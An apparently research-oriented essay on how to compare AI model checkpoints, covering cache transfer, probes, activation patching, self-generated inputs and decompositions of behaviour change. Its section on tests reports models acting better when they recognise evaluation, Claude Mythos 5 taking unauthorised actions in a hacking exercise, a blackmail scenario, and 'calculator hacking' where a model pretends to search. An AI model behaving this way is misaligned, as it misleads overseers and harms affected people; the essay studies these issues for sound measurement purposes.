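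To find which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle transferred the cache one token at a time. They measured how similar the resulting next-token probabilities were to each checkpoint's own, using

s = D_base / (D_base + D_fine-tuned),

where each D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is 0 if the probabilities match the base checkpoint's and 1 if they match the fine-tuned one's.

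When Qwen2.5's base checkpoint used the fine-tuned checkpoint's cache, the score for several behaviours jumped at a few system-prompt and template tokens, hardly moved over the user's message, then rose again at the template tokens just before the answer. In Qwen3.5, which has no system prompt, the scores for the behaviours in the first two rows of the table were still between 0.02 and 0.17 at the end of the user's message, and almost all of the change came at the last few template tokens.

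The template tokens were the same in every training example, whereas the users' messages varied. Loos and Eberle suggest that training can therefore store a general behaviour at the template tokens. The model's activations at tokens before the user's message also can't depend on that message, so any change there has to be the same for every request. Loos and Eberle describe another group's experiment, which supports this explanation. Keeping the keys and values at template tokens close to the base model's during training reduced the spread of harmful behaviour to unrelated subjects.

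How a behaviour divides between reading the prompt and writing the answer can change with training. When Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned at the usual learning rate, it stopped answering in German when it used the base cache. At 10 times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and full fine-tuning at the usual rate gave 60% to 62%. Stronger training seems to make the answer-writing weights sufficient for the behaviour as well. A behaviour that disappears without its template after light fine-tuning may therefore persist without it after stronger training.

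### Representation and readout

Laubrock's main comparisons used no chat template, but much of the effect of post-training again appeared at the tokens between the text and the answer. To see what the models represented about a text, Laubrock trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether a human or an AI wrote it.

The probes did far better than the models' own answers. Their median d′ was 1.35 for the short messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, while many of the answers scored near or below zero. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, which makes their success less surprising. The probe results show that the information was available in the activations, but not that later layers used it.

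The post-trained version of Qwen3 scored a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that human texts pushed the model towards "AI" more than AI texts did. Reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain the scores below zero, because such a bias lowers the preference for "AI" equally on all texts and leaves their order unchanged.

Laubrock then trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. Their d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth at the tokens of the judged text. It fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. Law and Gold inferred roughly the same pattern in their monkeys, with a stable signal and a changed readout. The evidence for stability comes mainly from the short messages, because the probes often scored too close to perfect on the longer texts for a small change to show.

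Activation patching between checkpoints gave a similar result. In OLMo 2 and another model, Apertus, Laubrock swapped activations between the base checkpoint and the one after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

At layer 16 of 32, replacing the Apertus base checkpoint's activations for the text with the fine-tuned checkpoint's left the score on the textbook summaries at 0.43. Replacing the activations for the tokens after the text instead lowered the score to −0.42. From layer 14 upwards, the activations for the tokens after the text accounted for the change in both models. In lower layers, the text's own activations accounted for part of the change in Apertus (22% to 46% when moved into the base checkpoint) and none of it in OLMo 2.

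By layer 16, the later tokens have already gathered information from the text through attention, so the difference may have arisen earlier.

The score of −0.42 is much lower than the fine-tuned checkpoint's own −0.04, so the patch shifted the score almost twice as far as fine-tuning did. Among Laubrock's layer hybrids, 6 of 18 from Apertus and 4 of 18 from OLMo 2 also scored reliably outside the range of the original checkpoints. An Apertus hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned checkpoint scored 0.73, better than either original. No hybrid fell outside the range on the short messages, so the effect depends on the texts as well as the models.

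Post-training had the opposite effect on a different judgment, whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes could decode the truth of these statements perfectly in all six base models, but the models' answers often didn't reflect it. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Apertus model's score from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible value, and the OLMo 2 model's from 0.80 to 3.36. Two other base models already had perfect scores.

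Laubrock also trained a probe on statements without negation and tested it on negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probe systematically mistook true negated statements for false ones and vice versa. It seems to have tracked whether the city and the country belong together, ignoring the "not". The base models may have been doing the same, but Laubrock didn't test whether their answers followed this pattern statement by statement. After fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way got the direction right.

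From about the middle of the network, the tokens after the statement again carried the change. But in OLMo 2, putting the fine-tuned activations for the statement's own tokens into the base checkpoint at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question. In that order, the statement's activations couldn't depend on the question, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded a negated sentence in general. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the highest figure for each was between 19% and 45%. A changed readout is therefore only part of the explanation.

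To test what determines the direction of such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of news texts. One version used correct human-or-AI labels, and another used random labels as a placebo. The table shows d′, averaged over three training runs per version.

| Texts judged | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
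| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels made the models worse at judging short messages, because features that indicate AI authorship in news tend to indicate human authorship in short messages. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model and applied it to the messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the correctly trained models and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

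This is good evidence that a little training can change which features of a text a model uses to answer "human or AI?" It doesn't explain why the developers' own post-training made the judgments worse. Training on ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline, but it used only about 2% of the original conversations and a lighter form of training.

### When a prompt looks like a test

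A checkpoint may also process a prompt differently because it resembles a test. Suppose a model cheats on 50% of tasks that it treats as real and on 10% of those that it treats as tests. If the earlier checkpoint treats 20% of an experimenter's prompts as tests, its measured rate of cheating is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%.

If the later checkpoint treats 80% of the same prompts as tests, its cheating rate is 18%. Cheating appears to have fallen by 24 percentage points, although both checkpoints would cheat equally often on tasks that neither treats as a test.

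Such recognition is now common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure covers a single version, so it can't show how recognition has changed between versions.

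*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own comparison of model versions. Anthropic examined its models' internal activations during simulated conversations and counted how often recognition of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% figure is much higher partly because it only requires a model to consider whether a prompt is a test, not to act on the answer. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction.

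peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured that effect directly in one task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The only change to the prompt was an opening sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Shortcuts without the sentence | Shortcuts with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
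| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model took the shortcut 23 points less often than the older one without the sentence and 46 points less often with it, although both models received the same prompt in each comparison. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The sentence had also looked especially revealing in earlier tests, so a typical hint may have a smaller effect. The 23-point gap may itself partly reflect recognition, because the task was an obvious trap even without the sentence.

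In a hacking exercise that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Giving all the models the same prompts can't settle this, because both explanations predict the improvement.

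Greenwald's sensitization, in which people guess an experiment's purpose, is a similar problem. But a checkpoint with an empty context has no memory of another condition, so it can recognise a test only from the prompt and its training, and clearing the context doesn't prevent that.

A placebo fine-tune might help control for differences in how well two checkpoints recognise evaluations. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues, who followed one model through its published checkpoints. They found that the base checkpoint already represented whether it was in an evaluation, and that supervised fine-tuning strengthened this representation. If ordinary fine-tuning has this effect, placebo fine-tuning should have it too, and comparing the fine-tuned checkpoint with the placebo would remove much of it. Experimenters would still need to measure recognition in both, since data about harmful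 behaviour may teach a model more about tests than harmless data do.

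## What happens when each checkpoint writes its own input?

Two checkpoints given the same prompt receive the same input only until their answers differ, because the tokens each one generates become part of its own input. This is the third way the same-input assumption can fail, and it affects any comparison of answers longer than one token.

Suppose two checkpoints, given the same text so far, choose different tokens 2% of the time. They still agree after n tokens with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the share of pairs that have parted after 50 tokens is

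1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

After 200 tokens it is 98%.

This calculation assumes the same rate for every prompt and at every step, but real rates vary across both. If the rate is 4% on half of the prompts and zero on the others, only 44% of pairs will have diverged after 50 tokens. If the rate is 10% for the first ten tokens and zero afterwards, the average over 50 tokens is still 2%, but 65% of pairs diverge within the first ten tokens, compared with 18% at a constant 2%.

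In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At each token of a trained version's answers to AIME problems, they measured how far its next-token probabilities were from the base model's. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of tokens for one version and more than 98% for the other. The average difference was largest at the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again near the end.

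Some of the divergence between the checkpoints' texts comes from random sampling rather than changed weights. Other differences don't matter, since two answers may have the same conclusion even if one uses "roughly" where the other uses "about".

### The divergence between whole answers

Let P₀(y) and P₁(y) be the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned checkpoints give to a complete answer y. Each is a product of next-token probabilities p₀ or p₁, one for every token given its history hₜ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P₁‖P₀) is the average of log[P₁(y)/P₀(y)] over answers that the fine-tuned checkpoint writes. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

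KL(P₁‖P₀) = Σₜ E[KL(p₁(·|hₜ) ‖ p₀(·|hₜ))], with hₜ from the fine-tuned checkpoint's answers.

Exchanging the checkpoints gives

KL(P₀‖P₁) = Σₜ E[KL(p₀(·|hₜ) ‖ p₁(·|hₜ))], with hₜ from the base checkpoint's answers.

This is the chain rule, and in both directions the average runs over one model's own texts. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) proves the rule in both directions and points out that if we measure the divergence in one direction but average it over the other model's texts, the result generally equals neither.

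A two-token example shows how much it can matter which checkpoint writes the text. Suppose the base checkpoint begins with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and fine-tuning reverses these figures. After "Sorry", the checkpoints make identical predictions. After "Sure", the KL divergence between their predictions is 1 in either direction. The first token contributes 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 whichever checkpoint writes. The second contributes an average of 0.9 when the base checkpoint writes and 0.1 when the fine-tuned checkpoint writes, so the totals are 2.66 and 1.86.

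In a more realistic experiment, Piskorz and colleagues trained a small model to match the predictions of a larger one that had instructions to use only Spanish. The small model learned to use Spanish in most versions of the experiment, but not when it trained on its own answers with the divergence weighted by its own probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the larger model, given the beginning of an English answer, still assigned a reasonable probability to continuing in English. If so, comparing the two models only on English answers would underestimate a difference that is obvious when each writes freely.

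### Whose text to use

Forcing a text through a model means supplying every token, without the model generating any, and recording its predictions and activations. This gives an experimenter four main options.

| Text | What the comparison measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first disagreement | The first choice on which the checkpoints differ, after identical text | One choice per prompt, and perhaps an unusual one |
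| Force both through the base checkpoint's text | How fine-tuning changes predictions along the old behaviour | May never reach the situations where the new behaviour appears |
| Force both through the fine-tuned checkpoint's text | How the base checkpoint's predictions differ along the new behaviour | The base checkpoint might almost never write such a text |
| Let both run freely | The whole difference in behaviour, including the effects of earlier choices | Activations no longer correspond token by token |

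The second and third options can give very different results for a behaviour such as refusal. If the base checkpoint's text complies for three paragraphs, the fine-tuned checkpoint may be unlikely to refuse in the fourth, and most of the difference between the checkpoints will appear in the first few tokens. The average difference over the whole text will then look small, even though the fine-tuned checkpoint would have refused if it had written its own response.

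Any number of checkpoints can process the same forced text. Meng and colleagues ran the final checkpoint's answers through the intermediate checkpoints of one training run. The differences from the base model grew throughout training, and grew fastest at the tokens where they were already largest. If each checkpoint had generated its own answers, changes in the text would have been mixed with changes in the predictions.

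Another approach is to fix the weights and vary the text. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* took prompts that two successive checkpoints answered differently, ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. The result describes how the earlier checkpoint represents the difference between the two answers, but it can't show how the later checkpoint represents either of them.

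### What one token can change

Zhou's four-cell test measures the two checkpoints at their first disagreement, so it doesn't show whether that token affects the rest of the answer. Zhou tested this separately on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, Zhou found the first disagreement about content, forced either the fine-tuned checkpoint's token or the base checkpoint's, and let the fine-tuned checkpoint write everything after it. The scoring ignored the forced token, so a token couldn't raise the score just by being part of the right answer.

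| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Problems | Correct after its own token | Correct after the base's token | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 1,120 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 3.2 (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Tulu, final | 1,243 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 2.5 (0.5 to 4.5) |

The differences are modest, about 36 and 31 problems, but they come from changing a single token. The same weights wrote both continuations, so the experiment measures how a changed input affects the fine-tuned checkpoint, not how the base checkpoint would have continued. The base checkpoint's token may have started a worse line of reasoning, or it may have been a token that the fine-tuned checkpoint wouldn't have written. A useful control to help separate these explanations is a third token that the fine-tuned checkpoint ranks as low as the base checkpoint's choice.

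Meng and colleagues changed more tokens. They let the base checkpoint write answers to AIME 2024 problems, but took the next token from a fine-tuned checkpoint wherever the two checkpoints' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. They tested two fine-tuned checkpoints. With the one that training had changed less, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to about 25%, the same as the fine-tuned checkpoint's own accuracy. Putting about 29 of the base checkpoint's tokens into the fine-tuned checkpoint's answers lowered accuracy to 8%. With the checkpoint that training had changed more, it took 280 substitutions to raise accuracy from 8% to 44%.

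Most of the substituted tokens were already likely under the base checkpoint. Where the two checkpoints' predictions differed most, the fine-tuned checkpoint's top-ranked token was among the base checkpoint's top three more than 80% of the time. The base checkpoint could evidently continue a good solution much more often than it could start one or keep it from going wrong. But the procedure ran the fine-tuned checkpoint at every token to decide where to substitute, so the base checkpoint depended on it more than the count of 38 tokens suggests.

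### Own text and foreign text

When both checkpoints process the fine-tuned checkpoint's answer, the text is one checkpoint's own work and foreign to the other. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, present evidence that this matters. They ran five chat models on one another's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of each next-token prediction,

H = −Σ p log p,

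which is zero when a model is certain of the next token. Each of the five had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The base checkpoint of one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, processed the same texts with no such advantage for the answers its fine-tuned version had written.

The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in models with about 70 billion. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Preference training then extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat template.

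Activations also differ between a model's own text and another model's. G. and Lindsey looked for directions in Llama's activations that tracked its entropy and its surprise, meaning how improbable it had considered the latest token. They searched first in the model's own conversations, then in conversations in the same format with another model's answers in place of its own. The two sets of directions were almost at right angles. A probe for uncertainty that works on a model's own text may therefore fail on another model's text, even though the weights are the same. However, the replacement answers came from a much smaller Qwen model, so they may also have differed in quality and style.

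Some of this unfamiliarity is temporary. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that when a model in its usual assistant role processes text it wrote in another role, surprise starts well above normal and falls as the context accumulates. A difference between checkpoints in the first few tokens of a forced text is therefore harder to interpret than one that persists.

Models' answers about authorship don't reliably match the information in their activations. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can use activations to separate a model's own news summaries from human-written ones, though the classifiers may be detecting AI writing in general. When Laubrock asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether short German messages came from a person or an AI, they labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, as AI-written. Those messages were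 written to sound human, which made the task harder. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on self-recognition as mixed.

The chat template marks everything in the assistant's turn as the model's own, whoever wrote it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the effect of this label by placing identical messages in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 models could also identify which messages were their own, and none of the other 12 could. When the researchers replaced a few directions in the activations with those from the user version, the seven configurations they tested stopped identifying the messages as their own.

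If an experimenter puts the base checkpoint's answer in the assistant's turn and runs the fine-tuned checkpoint on it, the fine-tuned checkpoint processes text that it didn't write but that is labelled as its own. Moving the answer to the user's turn would correct the label but change the template tokens, so neither arrangement reproduces ordinary generation.

Foreign text may also have less effect on what a model does next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in an invented scenario where a model can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences that the researchers wrote, or took from other models or other runs, had effects clustered near zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated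 the blackmail.

The model's earlier text was the same in each case, so the inserted words must explain the difference. Those that worked better than the handwritten versions may have done so because they fitted the preceding reasoning or because they were more specific. Either way, a weak response to forced text doesn't prove that the same idea would have no effect in a model's own reasoning.

Running both checkpoints on both texts helps with these problems, because each checkpoint then processes the other's unfamiliar answers as well as its own. If an activation is higher in the fine-tuned checkpoint on both texts, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the difference.

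### When small differences compound

The standard analysis of self-made inputs comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a program that copies well on the expert's recordings can still fail when it acts alone. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver, which may never show the car near the edge of the road. If a small mistake takes the car there, the program has no example of how to get back.

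Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would have reached. A first mistake at step t can lead to mistakes at all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The expected number is therefore at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

Ross and colleagues quote the looser bound T²ε, which also covers mistakes that are more common early on. Both grow with the square of the length of the task. With ε = 0.02 and T = 50, a test on the expert's recordings would find one mistake on average. If the program never recovered from its first mistake, it would make

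Σₜ (1 − 0.98ᵗ) ≈ 19

mistakes when acting alone.

For checkpoints, the base corresponds to the expert, and a mistake is any departure from its behaviour. Another checkpoint can agree with the base on 98% of the tokens in the base's text and still behave very differently when both run freely. But the worst case assumes no recovery. If one mistake leads to at most u extra mistakes, Ross and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the program reaches by itself. Language models sometimes recover. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, the same idea often came back later.

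Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, lets the program act, has an expert give the correct action for each situation the program reached, and adds those answers to the training data. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The equivalent for checkpoints is to feed the fine-tuned checkpoint's text to the base model, which gives the base model's predictions in contexts that the fine-tuned checkpoint created.

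Later theoretical results are less favorable to learning from recordings alone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that errors must compound in the worst case, because a program has no information about situations missing from its data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives examples in which errors grow exponentially with the length of the task. The actions in those examples are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, so the examples don't apply directly to a choice among tokens.

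### Agents and eyes

An agent is a model that can run commands, edit files and send messages through a surrounding program, which adds the results to the model's context. Its choices therefore change its environment as well as its own text. Suppose two checkpoints get the same programming task, and one edits a file while the other first runs the tests. If both then open that file with the same command, they will get different contents, whereas in a plain conversation writing the same tokens would add the same text to both contexts.

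To repeat a step fairly, an experimenter has to restore the context, files, running programs and any connected services to the same state. That is feasible in a sealed test environment, but not when the agent has written to a person, who will remember the first message when answering the second. Feeding a checkpoint another agent's transcript avoids this problem and shows which command the checkpoint would have chosen next, but the transcript contains results only for the commands that the other agent ran.

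G. and Lindsey didn't test agents. They note that it's unknown how own and foreign text affect a model when its context keeps switching between its own words, documents and tool output. The entropy results from short conversations may not carry over to agents.

An animal similarly changes its own visual input when it moves its eyes. If training teaches a monkey to look at the most informative part of a picture, neurons in its visual cortex may respond differently even if their own synapses haven't changed. Requiring the monkey to keep its eyes still rules out this explanation, much as forced text does, but it also stops the monkey from using part of what it has learned.

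The experimenter could instead hold the monkey's gaze still and move the picture to imitate the monkey's earlier eye movements. The image on the retina would be roughly the same, but the brain would lack corollary discharge, the signal that normally accompanies an animal's own movements. Nearly all animals have such signals. Li and colleagues give the examples of crickets, which suppress their response to their own chirps, and people, who can't tickle themselves.

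A language model has no separate signal of this kind, so replaying a checkpoint's own answer with the same prompt and template reproduces its activations, apart from rounding differences. The uncertainty arises when the text comes from the other checkpoint.

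## Can the effect of new inputs be separated from the effect of new weights?

Suppose a company replaces a base checkpoint with a fine-tuned one, and refusals rise. The users' requests may have changed at the same time, and so may the model's tools and instructions. Whether the comparison should control for these input changes depends on what caused them.

### Confounders and mediators

If a news event leads users to send more risky requests in the week of the release, the requests would have changed whichever checkpoint was running. This change is a confounder, and an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the new weights should control for it.

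But the fine-tuned checkpoint may produce more follow-up questions, and users may respond by describing riskier plans. The riskier inputs are then a mediator, a step on the path from the new weights to the refusals. A checkpoint's earlier replies and the files an agent has edited are also mediators. Removing the mediators leaves only the direct effect of the weights, while the total effect also includes the effects that pass through mediators.

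The two effects can have opposite signs. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, retells the case of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill could directly cause some clots but reduce the total by preventing pregnancies.

Pearl distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. For the controlled direct effect, the experimenter sets the mediator to a chosen value. For the natural direct effect, the mediator keeps the value it would have had in each subject without the treatment. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not the patient takes the drug.

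Testing both checkpoints on experimenter-written prompts measures a controlled direct effect of the new weights, while testing them on contexts from the base checkpoint's actual use measures a natural direct effect. Suppose only the fine-tuned checkpoint searches the web, and it misbehaves only after reading search results. It will look harmless on the base checkpoint's conversations, which contain no search results, but not on an experimenter-written prompt that includes them.

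In people, the natural direct effect is hard to measure because the experimenter has to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken without the treatment. That means testing the same patients twice, which Pearl says is rarely feasible. With checkpoints, the experimenter can save the contexts the base checkpoint received and run the fine-tuned checkpoint on the same ones.

### A method from demography

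One population can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because they are more likely to die at each age. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for calculating how much of the difference comes from each. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who did not know of Kitagawa's work, each published a version based on regression to study wage gaps. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression version. Many researchers now call both methods the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

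For checkpoints, let pₖ and qₖ be the shares of old and new inputs that belong to category k, and let r⁰ₖ and r¹ₖ be the base and fine-tuned checkpoints' refusal rates in that category. The change in the overall rate is

Σ pₖ(r¹ₖ − r⁰ₖ) + Σ (qₖ − pₖ)r⁰ₖ + Σ (qₖ − pₖ)(r¹ₖ − r⁰ₖ).

The first sum is the effect of new behaviour on the old mix of inputs, the second is the effect of the new mix on the old behaviour, and the third is their interaction. Here is an invented example:

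| Context | Share of old inputs | Share of new inputs | Base refuses | Fine-tuned refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Risky | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The base checkpoint refuses 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8% of the old inputs. The fine-tuned checkpoint refuses 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 60 = 20.8% of the new inputs, so refusals have risen by 15.0 percentage points. The fine-tuned checkpoint would refuse 9.6% of the old inputs, and the base checkpoint would refuse 13.4% of the new ones. Of the 15.0 points, 3.8 come from the changed behaviour (9.6 − 5.8), 7.6 from the changed mix (13.4 − 5.8), and the remaining 3.6 from the interaction between the two.

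A company that tests both checkpoints on its old prompts will find a rise of 3.8 points, about a quarter of the rise its users experience. If it tests both on the new prompts, it will find 7.4 points, about half. Kitagawa also gave a two-part version, which splits the interaction equally by using the average of the old and new values as weights. This version assigns 5.6 points to behaviour and 9.4 to the mix, as does the Shapley value.

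The result also depends on how finely the contexts are categorised. Suppose the base checkpoint refuses 30% of the time in mildly risky contexts and 70% of the time in severely risky ones. If a quarter of the old risky contexts were severe, it would refuse in 40% of them overall. If three quarters of the new ones are severe, it would refuse in 60%, with no change in weights. An analyst who knew only that the contexts were "risky" would mistake that rise for a change in behaviour.

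The risk of mistaking an input effect for a model effect is greatest when a method attributes whatever it can't explain to the model. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests whether a changed mix of cases or a shift in the inputs can explain why a credit-scoring model got worse, then attributes the rest to the model itself. The rest includes the effect of any input change that the earlier steps missed.

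Regression avoids coarse categories but makes its own assumptions. In one test in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), the Oaxaca-Blinder method ranked the most important variable last because its linear model didn't fit the data.

An experimenter with two checkpoints can run the base checkpoint on the new inputs and count the refusals, without using categories or regressions. Demographers and economists need those methods because they can't give one population's death rates or wages to another.

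### When users adapt to a new model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of crossed experiment with two image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Participants had at least ten attempts at writing a prompt to reproduce a target picture. The researchers assigned each participant a generator at random and didn't say which one it was. DALL-E 3's users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. Because of the random assignment, any systematic difference between the two groups' prompts must have come from the generators. The prompts were therefore a mediator, meaning that the choice of generator affected the images partly by changing what people wrote.

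The researchers later ran both groups' prompts through both generators and measured how similar each image was to its target. When each model used its own users' prompts, DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. When both models used the DALL-E 2 users' prompts, DALL-E 3 scored 0.0084 higher. Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the improvement came from the better model and half from users adapting to it.

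But the half they credit to users includes the interaction between prompts and generator. When they gave the DALL-E 3 users' prompts to DALL-E 2, the gain was only 0.0020, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The interaction is therefore about 0.006, more than a third of the total gain. If we changed the prompts first and the generator second, the prompts would account for 12% of the gain and the generator for 88%. The longer prompts seem to have helped mainly because DALL-E 3 could follow them.

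A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before the image generator receives it. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. Users never saw the rewritten prompts, so an experimenter who saved only what they typed would have compared the wrong inputs. A chatbot's inputs could also change without users seeing it if a company changes the system prompt on the day it releases a new checkpoint.

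### Running a new model in old conversations

OpenAI runs unreleased models on old conversations to predict how the models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. They then measured how often each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour occurred in the new replies and compared these rates with those in real use after the release.

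This measures the new model's behaviour on its predecessor's inputs, the counterpart of the 9.6% in the invented example. It will predict the rate after release only if the inputs hardly change or the change doesn't affect the rate. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Among prohibited kinds of content whose rates changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

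The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

To test whether changed inputs caused the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's. The weights and test software were the same in both runs, so only the conversations could explain a difference. The rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the largest errors arose because the test software didn't behave like the real product.

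The factor of 2.5 doesn't separate confounders from mediators. GPT-5.4's conversations took place later and contained its own earlier replies, and its users may have adapted to it. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one deployment to the next, although the largest changes came between deployments. Updates to system prompts may explain some of this variation. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore attribute a change to a new model even though changes that large also happen without one.

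### Inputs that only one checkpoint meets

The decomposition requires the base checkpoint's refusal rate in every category of the new inputs. The old records don't contain this rate for categories that never occurred before. Suppose 5% of the new inputs belong to such a category. The base checkpoint might refuse none of them or all of them, so its overall refusal rate on the new inputs is uncertain by 5 percentage points, a third of the shift in the invented example.

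Researchers often estimate what would happen on new inputs by counting some old cases more than others. In the invented example, each old risky case would count 0.3/0.1 = 3 times and each ordinary one 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. If a category had no old cases, this calculation would divide by zero.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, respond by comparing behaviour only where the old and new inputs overlap. They study a single prediction model that moves to a new population, such as one that predicts employment and whose accuracy falls from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Their method builds a shared distribution that gives each kind of input a weight proportional to

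pₖqₖ/(pₖ + qₖ),

which is zero if either population lacks it.

We can apply the same idea to the two checkpoints in the invented example, where the shared distribution is 84% ordinary inputs and 16% risky ones. On these inputs, the base checkpoint refuses 8.08% and the fine-tuned one 12.96%, so changed behaviour accounts for 4.88 points. The other 10.12 points come from moving between the shared distribution and the two real ones. So far, the behaviour component has come out at 3.8, 7.4, 5.6 and 4.9 points, depending on the mix of inputs used to measure it.

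*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value to divide a change in performance among several changes in the data. The method also requires overlap, and the analyst must know which variables cause which. In one of its examples, the same model loses the same amount of accuracy in two situations, once because a cause of the outcome has shifted and once because the outcome itself has, so an analyst can't tell which happened from the accuracy figures alone. Similarly, a company's records may show that requests and refusals changed together without showing whether the new checkpoint changed the requests.

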